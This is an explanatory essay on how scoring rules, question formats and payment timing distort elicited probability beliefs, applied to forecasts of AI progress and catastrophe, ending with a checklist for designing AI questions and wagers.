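Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule in a setting where everyone knew the right answer. In each of ten rounds, students in Pittsburgh learned the chance, such as 3 in 10, that a random draw had picked a red urn rather than a blue one. They first had to report that chance, with an $8 prize at stake. About 60 people took part in each version of the experiment. All were told that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning, but the versions differed in what else they learned about the payment.

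| What participants learned about the payment | False reports | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chance of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description in words, without the numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% |

People who saw the exact chances without a calculator told the truth least often, and their false reports tended towards 50 percent. Reporting 70 percent instead of 80 percent lowers someone's overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, but raises it from 36 to 51 percent if the less likely urn comes up. One student kept answering 50 because "you get a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

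Risk aversion, measured at the end of the session, did not predict who did this. In a separate test, 162 people chose among the rule's pairs of winning chances without being asked for a belief, and most failed to pick the pair with the best overall chance. The problem therefore seems to come from the incentives themselves as well as from confusion about the task.

Hossain and Okui found that reports under their binarized rule came closer to the true probability than reports under the quadratic rule, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed this with separate groups of subjects. The binarized rule may be better than the quadratic rule and still discourage honesty. Danz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they explained the quadratic rule. A reanalysis of their original data, *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*,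 confirms the pull towards the centre.

The pull can change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition without showing the payment numbers, women put their chance of winning an arithmetic contest 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well. When participants saw the numbers, the gap was 4 points, which could easily have been chance.

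The incentive is even weaker for rare events. A forecaster who thinks an AI disaster has a 1 percent chance but reports 5 percent lowers her chance of winning by 0.16 percentage points, which costs her about a penny on an $8 prize.

### The question moves the answer

Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, hid the numbers and still found that reports depended on how he divided up the possibilities. He asked some people how likely they were to rank first or not first in a group of four, and their average answer for first was 38 percent. He asked others, under the same payment rule, to spread their probability over all four ranks, and they gave first place 22 percent. Sports bettors put a team's chance of winning at 46 percent in one format and 38 percent in another, and the format also shifted German households' inflation forecasts.

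Zihlmann treats each answer as a mixture of the person's belief and an even split among the categories offered. The even split gives first place 50 percent with two categories and 25 percent with four. This 25-point difference moved the average answer by 16 points, so the even split has a weight of 16/25, or 0.64. Removing it from the first group's answer gives (38 − 0.64 × 50)/0.36, or about 17 percent, and the second group's answer gives the same figure. People who looked overconfident in one format may have been underconfident. The correction assumes that the even split has the same weight in both formats, which nobody can check from these answers alone.

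Paying for accuracy may not be worthwhile at all. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which elaborate payment schemes, despite their theoretical advantages, did not always produce better data than simply asking. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular schemes discourage truthful answers. Their 2022 paper suggests asking for less information. Someone who needs to know only whether a belief is above 30 percent can ask just that, and a wrong answer can then cost the respondent a noticeable amount.

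### When nobody will be there to collect

If A is a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or be paid, w_A is zero and the best report under any scoring rule is zero. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the more familiar case of an employee asked to estimate the chance that her firm will go bankrupt this quarter. If her reward comes at the end of the quarter, she should report zero, because she can collect only if the firm survives.

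Leaving most answers unchecked does not cause distortion. A researcher who asks about ten scientific studies can repeat one of them, chosen at random, and pay according to the result. This multiplies the expected reward by a tenth in both outcomes, so the ratio of the weights stays at one. Distortion arises when the chance of getting paid depends on the answer, as it does for the employee.

One remedy is to pay forecasters immediately, scoring them against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the researcher randomly divides forecasters into groups and pays each group according to how close its median forecast is to another group's median. Everyone gets paid before any catastrophe, so a dollar is worth the same to a forecaster whether or not the catastrophe later happens.

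Lehmann describes their test of the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who each made ten forecasts. Some had no reward for accuracy, some earned money according to the outcomes, and some earned money by predicting what a team of "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, would say. The last group was significantly more accurate than the group without a reward. However, its members were predicting the forecasts of a team they had good reason to trust, whereas in the full method ordinary groups predict each other's forecasts.

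Reciprocal scoring measures what people expect others to say. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI catastrophe is 30 percent likely but expects the other group's median to be 3 percent. She earns most by pulling her own group's median down to 3 percent. Honesty is rewarded if she thinks the other group's median is a better guide to the truth than her own opinion, but people with unusual views about AI seldom think that. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a picture-labelling game in which players earn points for matching labels. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write just "lynx" if she doubts that her partner knows the species.

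A self-resolving market tries to draw out that private knowledge. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and everyone else earns money according to how far she improved on the forecast before hers, taking the final forecast as the truth. If the final forecast is r, someone who moved the forecast from p to q earns

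r·ln(q/p) + (1−r)·ln[(1−q)/(1−p)].

For example, a forecaster who raises the forecast from 10 to 20 percent gains about 8.5 cents per dollar of scale if the final forecast is 25 percent, and loses about 3.7 cents if it falls back to 10 percent. She has a reason to reveal what she knows because later forecasters can see her number and will usually know more than she does.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everybody else is honest. They assume that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, that each has independent evidence, and that they would all agree if they had the same evidence. The last assumption is hard to accept for AI catastrophe. Many of the people who disagree about it have read the same papers, so later forecasters may move the forecast back to what they already believed. An early forecaster who expects this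 does best to report what the later ones will say, as happens with reciprocal scoring.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for questions whose answers nobody can check, and could not yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business. The evidence is sparse, and most schemes are so complicated that participants don't understand how their answers affect their pay.

### Questions that settle early, and panels

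A researcher can also replace the catastrophe with a related event whose outcome will be known while money is still useful. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel to predict the longest software task, measured in human expert time, that an AI model could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

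Such questions quickly show who is forecasting well, but they measure only belief in the substitute. Two people may both give a 60 percent chance to eight-hour tasks by 2028, while one thinks this would bring a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and the other a 40 percent risk. The researcher would still have to ask each of them for that risk, and could not pay them early for getting it right.

That leaves asking people directly, without making their pay depend on the outcome. A respondent then has nothing to hedge and nothing to lose by naming a high risk of extinction. She also has little reason to think hard, and she may want to encourage one policy or another. The institute's panel includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and successful forecasters, along with members of the public. These were its answers in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which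 the institute defined as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost:

| | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panel members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Median year, if they do | 2050 | 2047 |

The 2050 forecast is conditional on AGI happening at all. Taken at face value, if AGI has an 80 percent chance of ever happening, and a 50 percent chance of happening by 2050 if it ever does, then it has a 40 percent chance of happening by 2050. Saying that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050 would overstate their confidence.

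The event in the question is also a majority opinion, so a panel member who expects her colleagues to declare AGI too early should give an earlier date than she believes is correct. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after readers pointed out an error involving a similar question, which asked panel members to predict the panel's view.

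Medians also hide a good deal of disagreement, so a single figure for what experts believe may match the views of only a few. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Honest and wrong

Even a perfect measurement of people's beliefs would not show whether those beliefs were correct. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checks 18 months of forecasts, including his own, against what happened. He joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also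 gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for that was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Todd attributes these misses to errors in his reasoning. He had no bet to hedge, so payoff weights aren't needed to explain them. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a score rising from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as one rising from 10 to 20 percent.

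Disinterested people weren't the most accurate, either. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies, who have the most obvious financial reasons to exaggerate, came closest and were only a little too optimistic. Some other forecasts clearly overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

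Most of these questions depend on the same trend, so the results are weaker evidence about who forecasts well than the same number of independent questions would give. A group that expects fast progress will look good on nearly all of the questions in a year when progress is fast. The results do show that removing every distortion from a question about AI would not have made most of the answers right.

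### A checklist for an AI question or wager

- Estimate what a dollar will be worth to the respondent in each outcome, and publish the estimate with her answer. If a dollar in a boom might be worth anything from half as much to just as much, a price of 25 cents means a credence of between 25 and 40 percent.
- Pay before the event can change what money is worth. If that is impossible and nobody may be left to collect, don't make the payment depend on the outcome.
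- Ask what else she stands to gain or lose, including her job and her shares. Ask too whether she can influence the event or has inside information about it.
- If there are several questions, pay for one at random, and make sure that she can't profit by spoiling one answer to improve another.
- Tell her truthfully that honesty pays best, and keep the table of payments for people who ask to see it.
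- Give half the respondents different answer categories, such as five periods instead of "before 2030 or not", and see whether the result moves.
- If other people's opinions will settle the question, say so wherever the figure appears, and ask for her own view separately.
- In a wager, have both sides write down their credences, their discount rates and any other reasons for betting. Then vary the odds until one of them refuses.
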